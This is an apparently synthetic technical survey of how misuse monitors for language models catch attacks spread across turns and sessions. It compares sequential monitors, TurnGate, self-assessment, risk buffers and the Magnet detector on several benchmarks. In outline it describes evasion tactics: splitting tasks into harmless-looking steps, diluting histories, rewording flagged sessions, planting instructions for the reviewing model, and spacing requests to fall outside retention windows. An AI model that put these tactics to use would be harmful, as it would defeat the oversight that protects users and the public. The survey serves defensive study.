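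Other test sets also mix up these two tasks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some collections label every attempted attack as positive, while others label only the successful ones. Two detectors with the same recall may therefore have caught different kinds of attacks.

DeepContext's results may partly reflect the length and source of its test conversations. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the innocent conversations a median of four, and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns. Counting can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that raised an alarm around turn 4 would have flagged at least half of the innocent conversations, and DeepContext flagged about 3.5%. The sources of the conversations are a more serious concern. Most of the attacks came from red-teaming collections,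 in which people or programs try to break a model, while the innocent conversations came from ordinary chats and training data for assistants. DeepContext had also trained on other samples from some of the same collections. Part of its advantage over the guard models may therefore come from familiarity with the style of those collections, and a test with benign twins would show how much.

Conversation length can distort false-positive rates even when the detector doesn't use length as an input, because a running score has more time to reach the limit in a longer conversation. In the earlier example, the nurse's score reaches the limit on turn 16. If every innocent conversation in a test ended by turn 15, the test would show no false positives from conversations like the nurse's, even if it included a hundred of them.

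## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A running risk score rates each message separately and then combines the ratings, which don't record what the messages were about. If a job fraudster's cover letter and interview answers both score near zero, their total is also near zero. Only a monitor that reads both can notice that the names in them don't match. A language model can do this by reading the conversation so far at each turn and judging what the requests amount to together.

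### What goes in and what comes out

Pramod and colleagues, who compared 17 monitor set-ups, describe each one by three choices:

- The view is the part of the conversation that the monitor reads, such as everything so far, only the user's messages, or only the latest reply.
- The cadence is how often it reads. Some monitors run after every message, others only when the model has replied.
- The scoring function is the question it answers, for example whether the tasks look malicious together, or whether the model's latest action does.

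Their main monitors write two or three sentences of reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. Other monitors follow more steps, such as the one in *TRACE* (2026), which collects cues from the dialogue, scores an innocent and a hostile explanation of them separately, and then chooses how to respond.

Whole-number scores can be too coarse for setting a good threshold. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of innocent conversations, more than the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. Averaging five scores for the same message allows finer thresholds but requires five times as much output.

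A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50, which is chance level. Counting the different scores a monitor gives is an easy way to spot this failure, and here the count had dropped from 303 to 10.

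### Sequential monitors and DecomposedHarm

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to harmful tasks split into steps that look harmless. A sequential monitor rereads the list of requests each time a new one arrives. The team built a dataset, DecomposedHarm, by splitting harmful tasks for agents in this way, and people checked the results. Its agent portion has 582 harmful sequences and 583 innocent ones. A label marks the step at which the harmful aim becomes achievable, and any flag at or before that step counts as correct.

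The team wrote nine prompts for the monitor. The simplest has the monitor estimate the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal. Others add a list of harm categories or eight worked examples. Another has it list up to five guesses at the user's goal, each with a probability of harm, and the highest probability becomes the final estimate. All nine include the user's messages and the results from the agent's tools, but not the agent's replies.

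Pramod and colleagues reused the dataset and the prompts. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side, so they had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write the agent's replies and invent the tools' output. They then ran the prompts on Gemma, allowing at most 10% of innocent conversations to be flagged. Five of the nine prompts caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful conversations. With the other four, which included worked examples, Gemma gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of the innocent conversations, so no threshold kept them within the limit. The examples of attacks seem to have made Gemma misclassify innocent conversations as attacks, although two of these four prompts did work on Qwen3.6.

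Yueh-Han Chen's team reported that sequential monitors still perform well on cheap models, and Pramod and colleagues found mostly the same in a retest. Using their own prompt, which has the monitor read the full conversation, they caught 97% of the harmful conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 88% with the two-billion-parameter version. Running a model that small alongside a large one adds very little cost.

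These recall figures probably overstate how well the monitors would do in practice. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message still caught 78% of the harmful conversations, so many of the steps looked harmful on their own. Reading the whole conversation raised this to 96%. The monitor would have to rely much more on the history in a campaign whose steps looked as innocent as those in DecompBench, where guard models let about 97% of them through. Gemma was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so the replies could have contained hints of it. The researchers checked this by regenerating 50 conversations without giving Gemma the goal, and the monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before.

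### What rereading costs

A language model charges, in computing time or money, for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. Leaving out small details, the cost of monitoring one conversation is

cost = p_in × (tokens read, added over all checks) + p_out × k × (tokens written, added over all checks),

where p_in and p_out are the prices per token, and k is the number of scores averaged at each check.

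The first term grows fast. If a conversation has n messages of m tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads nm tokens in total. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads

m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1) / 2.

Over a conversation of 70 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 14,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 497,000. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly doubles the first total and quadruples the second. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, because monitors can skip some messages. Asking the monitor to reason step by step can make its output ten to a hundred times longer.

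### Long and diluted histories

If a long conversation doesn't fit in the monitor's context window, the service has to cut or summarise it, and may lose the early step that explains a later one. Even when everything fits, the messages that point to harm may be a small part of the text.

An adversary can dilute the history by mixing in unrelated requests. Yueh-Han Chen's team found that this made the harm harder to recognise. When Pramod and colleagues put an innocent request into about half of the gaps between harmful steps, recall fell by only one to five percentage points. But this dilution was mild, because a task with seven harmful steps gained three innocent requests on average, so most requests still belonged to the attack. Ten innocent requests for every harmful one would be a harder test, though the adversary would also have to pay for many answers they didn't need.

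Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues which found that monitors often do better when given less of the history. Extract-and-evaluate, a method from that work, uses two model calls. The first reads the conversation and copies out at least five suspicious or otherwise relevant quotations. The second gets only those quotations and the user's first message, and gives the score. Pramod and colleagues also cite Hills and colleagues, who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. For long histories, a monitor that reads the whole conversation may therefore still need something like the running record it was meant to replace.

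### The harm window

A monitor that flags 96% of harmful conversations may still flag them at the wrong moment. Once an agent has emailed stolen data to someone, no later alarm can bring it back. An alarm on the first message, on the other hand, interrupts a conversation in which nothing has happened yet. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each conversation, and count a flag as timely only if the monitor's first one falls inside it. They define it using three points:

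- E, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful.
- O, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful aim.
- O_exec, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out that aim.

The window runs from E to O_exec. In one of their test conversations, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, the agent drafts an email designed to trick employees into sending their passwords (message 14). At message 25, which is E, it commits to sending the email. It later logs in with a stolen password, and at message 67 it commits to forwarding company data to the attacker. The tool call at message 68, which is O_exec, forwards the data. The window is therefore 25 to 68, and an alarm at message 71 comes too late.

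The table shows how several monitors did on split tasks. Each used Gemma 4 and flagged at most 10% of innocent conversations. The last row is for the simplest prompt from Yueh-Han Chen's team.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | That action | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation | The tasks together | 96% | 17% |
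| Whole conversation | Agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracted quotations | Agent's behaviour | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool results | Chance of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

The monitor with the best recall had nearly the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor in the second row raised its first flag before E in 57% of the harmful conversations.

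Some of those early flags look defensible. The researchers examined 21 of the early flags, which often fell on preparatory steps. The conversation up to the flag contained nothing harmful in only one case. In the password example, an alarm on the draft email at message 14 would count as too early, although many security teams would welcome it. The second monitor also lost points because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, which is arguably the best moment to step in. Accepting flags up to four messages before E raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

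The scores are also too high because the researchers picked each threshold on the same innocent conversations they used for the test. Choosing it on separate ones lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average. The position of E is uncertain as well. A language model placed it, and when a second model labelled 40 conversations, the two labels fell on exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The median window is only ten messages long, so a small disagreement about where it starts can change whether a flag counts.

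The benchmark's results on prompt injection are another reason to judge what the agent does. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The innocent versions of these conversations contain the same hidden instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that judged the conversation's content had an AUC of 0.52 on the prompt injection conversations, about the same as guessing. Prompting it to judge the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.985, and lowered it by less than 0.01 on split tasks.

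Even the monitors that judged actions often flagged conversations in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful conversations in which the agent instead refuses at the first harmful step, and most monitor models flagged between 28% and 48% of them. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. The flags don't help a defender who wants to stop a harmful reply, but they might help one who wants to know which users keep attempting misuse.

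Lowering the limit on false positives from 10% to 2% left five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type on Gemma without a usable threshold.

### TurnGate: reading the reply before it goes out

A monitor that reads only the user's questions can't predict whether the model will answer in general terms or supply the last detail a harmful plan needs. Shen and colleagues' TurnGate system therefore waits until the model has written its reply, then either delivers it or replaces it with a refusal.

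At turn t, TurnGate reads xₜ, which consists of the earlier questions and answers, the new question and the reply waiting for delivery. Let Suff(xₜ, g) equal 1 if all this would give a capable person enough to achieve the harmful aim g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is the first at which it equals 1:

t* = min{ t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }.

If no turn reaches that point, t* is infinite and the monitor should let everything through. TurnGate doesn't have access to g when deployed, so it has to learn from labelled conversations how to recognize that a conversation is approaching such a point.

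To get those labels, the team built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from 200 harmful and 200 innocent aims in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful aim, an automated attacker questioned a commercial model and chose its next question according to the answers. When one line of questioning failed, it went back and tried another. After every answer, a judge checked whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the aim, and the turn at which it did became t*. The same program pursued the innocent aims, which share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. Twenty conversations per aim gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 innocent dialogues. All the conversations about one aim went into the same part of the data, so TurnGate was tested only on aims it had not trained on.

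TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B. The team first trained it on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. This second stage rewarded TurnGate for blocking exactly at t* and for letting earlier turns pass. It penalized TurnGate for letting t* pass, for blocking an innocent conversation and for blocking a harmful one too soon. The penalty for blocking too soon was smaller the closer the block came to t*.

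The table compares it with other monitors on the test conversations. "Missed" means that the monitor had not blocked the conversation by t*.

| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at t* | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
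| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, and it stopped half of those earlier than necessary. The team's own version of the sequential monitor (fourth row) missed more than twice as many attacks as TurnGate and blocked twice as many innocent users. Llama Guard let nearly everything through, and having another model summarise the conversation for it first made almost no difference.

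The third row shows the value of the turn labels. The same small model, trained only with labels for whole conversations, missed few attacks but blocked most of them early, along with 39% of the innocent conversations. The case for reading the replies is weaker. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when given the replies than without them, although it also blocked fewer innocent users. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the replies, so TurnGate's advantage may come mostly from its training.

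Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks and only seven became blocks at the right turn. The gain is therefore only partly due to better timing, which is how Shen and colleagues present it. One of their measures also shows how early the early blocks were. It gives full credit for a block at t* and partial credit, t / t*, for an earlier one, so blocking at turn 1 when t* is 4 scores 0.25. TurnGate scored 0.602 on this measure, of which exact blocks contributed 0.414. Dividing the remainder by the share of conversations blocked early gives (0.602 − 0.414) / 0.409, or about 0.46 per early block. On average, these blocks came a little under halfway to the harmful turn.

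Blocking a real attacker early does no harm, but at that point the monitor can't distinguish attackers from innocent users. In one of the team's examples, a three-turn academic conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking, TurnGate let every turn through, while three other monitors each stopped the conversation at a different turn. A monitor that acts on the first sensitive words will stop many users like this one. TurnGate still stopped one innocent conversation in six, but those conversations were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary users would be lower.

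TurnGate did much worse outside the field it had trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, against 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41% of the chemistry attacks, against 12% for the chemistry version, and blocked 26% of innocent chemistry conversations, against 3%. A service would need labelled attacks from every field it wanted to protect.

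In a live test, the automated attacker could respond to each block by going back and trying another route. Its success rate rose from 26% of the harmful aims after one round of five attempts to almost 68% after five rounds. Each blocked conversation is strong evidence about the user, but TurnGate does not retain it for the next conversation.

Chat services usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. A service using TurnGate would have to give that up for every user, because the check can't begin until the reply is complete. Shen and colleagues describe the delay from the check itself as negligible. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) runs three checks before the model answers, so that some attacks never reach it, and a fourth that reads the finished reply and can withhold it.

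### Self-assessment after the reply

A service can also deliver the reply first and judge the conversation afterwards. *THRD* does this for one of its checks and applies the result at the next turn, on the grounds that one partly helpful answer rarely completes an attack. Anthropic separates the judgement from the conversation altogether. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates its own conversations, which it has done on real traffic since June 2026.

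After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation. Recording refusals separately lets the service use an attempt as evidence without treating it as completed harm, which avoids the confusion in Pramod and colleagues' test.

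The method avoids most of the computation needed to reread the conversation. Claude has already processed the whole conversation to write its reply, and the results are still in a temporary store called the KV cache, so the assessment adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2%, while some separate safety models use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

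On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier is itself a language model with written instructions, these figures measure agreement between two models, and the share of all real misuse that Claude catches could be higher or lower. Misuse that both models overlook doesn't affect the 78%, and misuse that only Claude catches counts as a false positive. Anthropic reports that self-assessment has in fact revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

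Because misuse is rare, most flags may be ones the stronger classifier would not have raised, even at a 1% false-positive rate. The priority score therefore matters a lot to reviewers.

In a test of four model sizes, according to 凤凰网, the assessor's recall rose from about 16% with the smallest model to 96% with the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. To train Claude for the task, the article says, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct labels. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training, recall on those subjects hardly fell. TurnGate did much worse in a new field, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

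O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has persuaded the model to help may also persuade it to give a favourable assessment. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't already persuaded it. However, *THRD* cites evidence that models recognise harmful content better when they evaluate it than when they write it, so a model might well recognise that an answer it has just given is harmful. The 94% figure suggests that self-assessment usually works on the traffic Anthropic sees, but most of those users probably weren't trying to fool it. O’Shei expects services to keep an independent check as well, which seems sensible.

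Self-assessment worked poorly as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block replies reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages triggered a block and keep trying variations. Anthropic therefore sends the reply without showing the user the rating. This gives attackers nothing to adjust to, but any harm the reply could do has already begun.

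Delayed detection suits long-running misuse. Every night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026, the ratings revealed a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

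## Following one account across sessions

Every method that watches a single conversation starts over when the user opens a new one, but the user keeps all the earlier answers. A running risk score returns to zero, a recurrent network's hidden state resets, and a monitor that rereads the transcript gets an empty one.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They divided two harmful tasks, phishing and making an incendiary weapon, into steps and gave them to nine models in three ways: all in one message, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a new session. An attempt counted as successful if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded with one message, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the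 failures when the sessions were separate. Results varied widely between models, and splitting gave the attacker no meaningful advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

### What the service has to keep

To follow an account across sessions, a service needs a stable identifier for the user and a record that outlasts each session. The record can be much smaller than the conversations if the service uses a risk budget, which needs one number per account, or a similarity limit, which needs embeddings. But a monitor that judges requests together needs their text, and one that judges what the model revealed also needs the replies.

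A smaller record is also less useful later. If a service keeps only a score, nobody can reread the conversation to check whether a flag was a mistake, or search old sessions for a newly discovered kind of attack.

Even a service that keeps every conversation has to decide what to show the monitor. A single conversation tends to stay on one subject, but an account's history may contain only a handful of relevant requests among months of unrelated work.

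### The latest requests or the riskiest ones

The simplest choice is a rolling window, which contains the account's last k requests:

1. When a request arrives, the service adds it to the window.
2. If the window now has more than k requests, the service drops the oldest.
3. A classifier reads the window and judges the user.

Brown and colleagues used this as a baseline in their 2025 benchmark, with k below 100 because of the classifier's limited context length. It worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many innocent ones, which pushed the earlier evidence out of the window. Evidence can also be lost without any intention to deceive, since a coding agent can fill a window of 100 in an hour of ordinary work.

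Their alternative is a buffer of the account's m riskiest requests, whatever their age:

1. A filter scores the new request alone.
2. The service adds the request to the buffer.
3. If the buffer now has more than m requests, the service drops the one with the lowest score.
4. A language model reads the buffer, from the most to the least suspicious request, and labels the user harmful or benign.
5. If the label is "harmful", the service denies the user's later requests.

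In this invented example, both stores have room for three requests, and A, C and F are pieces of one harmful task.

| New request | Risk score | Rolling window | Highest-risk buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | A | A |
| B | 0.1 | A, B | A, B |
| C | 0.6 | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| D | 0.2 | B, C, D | C, A, D |
| E | 0.1 | C, D, E | C, A, D |
| F | 0.4 | D, E, F | C, A, F |

By the last request, the buffer contains all three pieces of the task, while the window contains only one. None of the three requests scores high enough to justify a refusal, but to stay in the buffer they only have to score higher than the user's other requests.

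Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The buffer had room for 30 requests, so it held all of the shortest histories. The filter was the version of Llama Guard 3 that they had trained on samples of the same attack. When this small model also read the buffer, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, read it instead, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

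The two AUCs in that comparison measure slightly different things. The 0.76 is the small model's AUC for single requests, whereas the buffer's AUC is for users, and a user supplies more evidence than a request. Still, the larger model gained five times as much, which suggests that the ability to connect requests matters, as well as which requests are chosen. The buffer also takes little compute, since it needs only one extra model call on up to 30 short texts.

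### When harmful requests are rare

The buffer's precision still fell when an attacker's harmful requests were a small part of the history. Brown and colleagues report that this dilution could significantly raise false positives for every classifier they tried.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an account has sent 400 requests, and the filter's scores for harmful and innocent requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.76. If 40 of the requests are harmful, a buffer of the 30 highest-scoring requests will contain about 11 of them. If only four are harmful, the buffer will contain one or two of them and 28 or 29 innocent requests. That is about four times as many harmful requests as in a rolling window of the same size, but an innocent user's buffer would look almost the same, so a service that flagged this attacker would also flag many innocent users.

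Under a similar bell-curve assumption, even an AUC of 0.86 gives a recall of only about 21% if the service accepts wrongly flagging 1% of innocent users who ask weapons-related questions, as those in this test did.

### CSTM-Bench: a buffer against the full log

Context windows are now large enough that a service could try to avoid the choice and give a model the account's entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this approach with a buffer on a new benchmark, CSTM-Bench (Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark).

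The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each for a different kind of attack. Each scenario gives an assistant a written policy, such as a rule that a customer-support agent must not reveal internal systems, and scatters an average of about four attack messages across roughly 20 to 40 sessions. Another 14 scenarios contain only ordinary work, and 14 more are innocent but look like attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more approval request.

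Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways. First, it read each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session broke the policy. Second, it read the full log in order. Third, it read a buffer of up to 50 messages that a program ranked as most surprising.

Azarafrooz then made a harder version, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the user's messages in each session that had been flagged when read separately. The model had up to six attempts per session and had to preserve concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. Afterwards, 12 of the 26 attacks contained no session that looked wrong by itself. Azarafrooz left the innocent scenarios unchanged.

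| What Claude read | Attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary work flagged (of 14) | Attack-like work flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The full log caught five of the 12 reworded attacks in which no single session looked wrong, but it missed six others in which the separate readings still found a bad session. Most sessions now looked like authorised work, and the model apparently treated one or two exceptions among dozens as noise. The longest log filled only 15% of the context window, so lack of space didn't cause the misses.

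The buffer did best on the reworded attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. Azarafrooz attributes this to the buffer leaving out innocent messages that would distract the model. That is doubtful, because the original attack scenarios had only 22 to 40 messages each, so a 50-slot buffer had room for all of them if each slot holds one message. The improvement might instead have come from the way the program merged or reordered messages, or from the instructions, which Azarafrooz had adapted to the buffer. A test with several hundred messages per account would separate these explanations.

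The samples are also small. Azarafrooz warns that the confidence intervals overlap and that the figures are only directional. All the models, including the one that did the rewording, came from Anthropic.

CSTM-Bench also covers a danger that grows with the amount of stored text, because the attacker wrote much of it. In some scenarios, messages that look harmless in separate sessions form an instruction to the reviewing model once a log combines them. In others, the attacker adds a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised drill. A monitor cannot verify this claim, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alarm as a missed attack.

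A model can reuse its earlier processing of a text only up to the first change, so when a buffer is edited, the model has to reprocess everything from that point on. An append-only log avoids this because new entries go at the end. In Azarafrooz's test, an average of 44% of the buffer, counted from the top, stayed the same from one check to the next. The buffer in the 2025 benchmark would have the same problem because it puts the most suspicious request first, and a new request at the top shifts everything below it.

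### Magnet: what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman object to any buffer that ranks messages as they arrive, because it may discard one that turns out to be essential. A login page or a paragraph of chemistry, for example, may matter only because of something the same user obtains weeks later. The two also distrust evidence about intent, because a user can give any request an innocent reason. Their detector, Magnet, ignores the requests and records what the model supplied.

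It needs a list of capabilities, which experts write in advance by breaking each kind of attack into its parts. The procedure is then as follows:

1. After session j, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each capability on the list as 1 (supplied) or 0 (not supplied). The result is a row of bits, vⱼ.
2. The service combines the rows with a bitwise OR, V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vⱼ. A capability in V is 1 if any session supplied it.
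3. If V contains a large enough share of the capabilities that some attack requires, the service flags the user.

Suppose an expert lists three parts for job fraud: a cover letter, interview answers and an invented reference. A user gets a cover letter in one session (1, 0, 0), a recipe in the next (0, 0, 0), another cover letter (1, 0, 0) and then interview answers (0, 1, 0). The recipe and the second letter add no new parts, so the inventory is now (1, 1, 0), or two parts out of three. If the service flags users who have received at least half the parts, it will flag this one, along with every honest applicant who has asked for the same help. If it requires all three, it won't flag this user until they also get an invented reference.

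Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 histories. One judged each session separately. The other, which they modelled on Azarafrooz's buffer, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
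| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1. The percentages are consistent with a set of 168 attacks and 168 innocent histories, with Magnet catching 126 of the attacks and the buffer catching 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that Magnet is better. The improvement over checking sessions separately is much more convincing, at about 50 more attacks caught. Magnet would have wrongly flagged six innocent histories, or 3.6%, though some of the histories counted as innocent were failed attacks, which a service might well want to know about.

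Magnet has a clearer advantage in a second test. The researchers copied the messages from one attack session many times to fill the buffer and push out the rest of the attack. The table shows recall on a sample of 100 attacks.

| Copies | Buffer of 20 | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The buffer's recall dropped sharply only once there were about as many copies as places in it. A buffer that merged near-identical messages would probably avoid this, and Azarafrooz's version seems to do some merging. Copies can't add anything to Magnet's inventory, so its recall should have stayed constant, but it varied by 11 percentage points. This variation is a good indication of how noisy the measurements are, and another reason to disregard the three-point difference in the main test.

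The researchers also mixed more and more innocent sessions into the attacks. In their results, this hardly affected any of the detectors, although they claim in the introduction that it weakened the buffer.

Magnet can find only attacks that someone has already broken down into parts, and the study covers two. Isak and Dressman compare it with signature-based detection in computer security, which is precise about known threats but doesn't recognise new ones. The list of parts also has to separate those needed for an attack from help that anyone might want, which is hard for a crime like job fraud.

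The inventory also never shrinks. Suppose each innocent session has a 1% chance of supplying each of three capabilities, independently. After ten sessions, fewer than one innocent user in a thousand has all three, but after a hundred sessions about a quarter do. A busy security consultant would accumulate all three sooner. Letting old entries expire would fix this, but it would miss someone who works slowly.

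Analyzing the model's output should help against the rewording in CSTM-Bench, which left the attacker's goal unchanged. However, Isak and Dressman didn't test Magnet on that benchmark. A detector that doesn't analyze requests records nothing when the model refuses, so a user whose fifty attempts have all failed still has an empty inventory.

### Reading summaries together

A service can also shorten a history by summarising it. Anthropic described two systems of this kind, Clio in December 2024 and hierarchical summarisation in early 2025.

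Clio is a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and the system uses embeddings to group similar descriptions. A model then names each group, and the system arranges the groups into broader ones and drops any that are too small to protect the privacy of the people in them. Brown and colleagues cite Clio as an early stateful defence for groups of users, while their own defence is for single users.

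Hierarchical summarisation was meant to monitor computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer's screen and keyboard. One model call summarises each interaction, and a second reads many of the summaries together to look for harm that is apparent only in aggregate. Clicking on an advertisement is harmless, for example, but an account that does so thousands of times is probably committing fraud. A person then reviews whatever the system flags.

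Summaries reveal repetition well but may lose the detail that connects different requests. "The user asked for help with a cover letter" accurately summarizes three conversations in the job fraud but omits the three different names. The service could tell the model to record names, but it would have to know beforehand that names matter, which is the difficulty Isak and Dressman raise about buffers. Clio's privacy rules would also forbid recording them.

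Anthropic's newer self-assessment system keeps the two levels, but the second starts from Claude's own verdicts instead of neutral descriptions, so it receives nothing from a conversation that Claude considered harmless. It could therefore miss a task split into pieces that all look harmless, whereas neutral summaries would at least have recorded each piece.

### The privacy cost of a stored history

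Many business customers have agreements that rule out a stored history. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that existing safety systems compatible with ZDR evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers. Those results would be enough for a running score, but not for a monitor that has to read the requests.

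Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the provider to keep prompts and outputs for the company's most capable models for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers most customers who previously had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's reason is that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign or hundreds of variations on one prompt, becomes visible only across many requests.

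By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. The system deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. A false alarm therefore reduces an innocent user's privacy even if nobody blocks the account, because a reviewer may read the conversation and Anthropic may keep it for longer.

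Many companies in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), they would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts before letting another company store their data. Some also have legal duties about who may see certain data, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

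Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's answer, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the start of its public beta in November. It works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's replies go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company retains a copy after the transfer.
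2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company can't read the conversations.

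On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays on its systems. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays for the storage.

Under EFS, the history still exists, but the customer holds it. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Automated systems can read an employee's conversations as much as before, and the employer now reviews those that are flagged.

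Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* objects that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't judge what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. If a task were split into six weekly requests, for example, a 30-day window would never contain more than five of them. Publishing the length would help customers assess the protection, but it would also help attackers.

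The arrangement suits a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, since the bank wants to know and can act. It offers much less protection if the customer is the adversary, because the flags go to that same customer. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible customers, which presumably excludes most adversaries. Storing each customer's data separately could also make it harder to link the parts of a campaign that runs through several companies.

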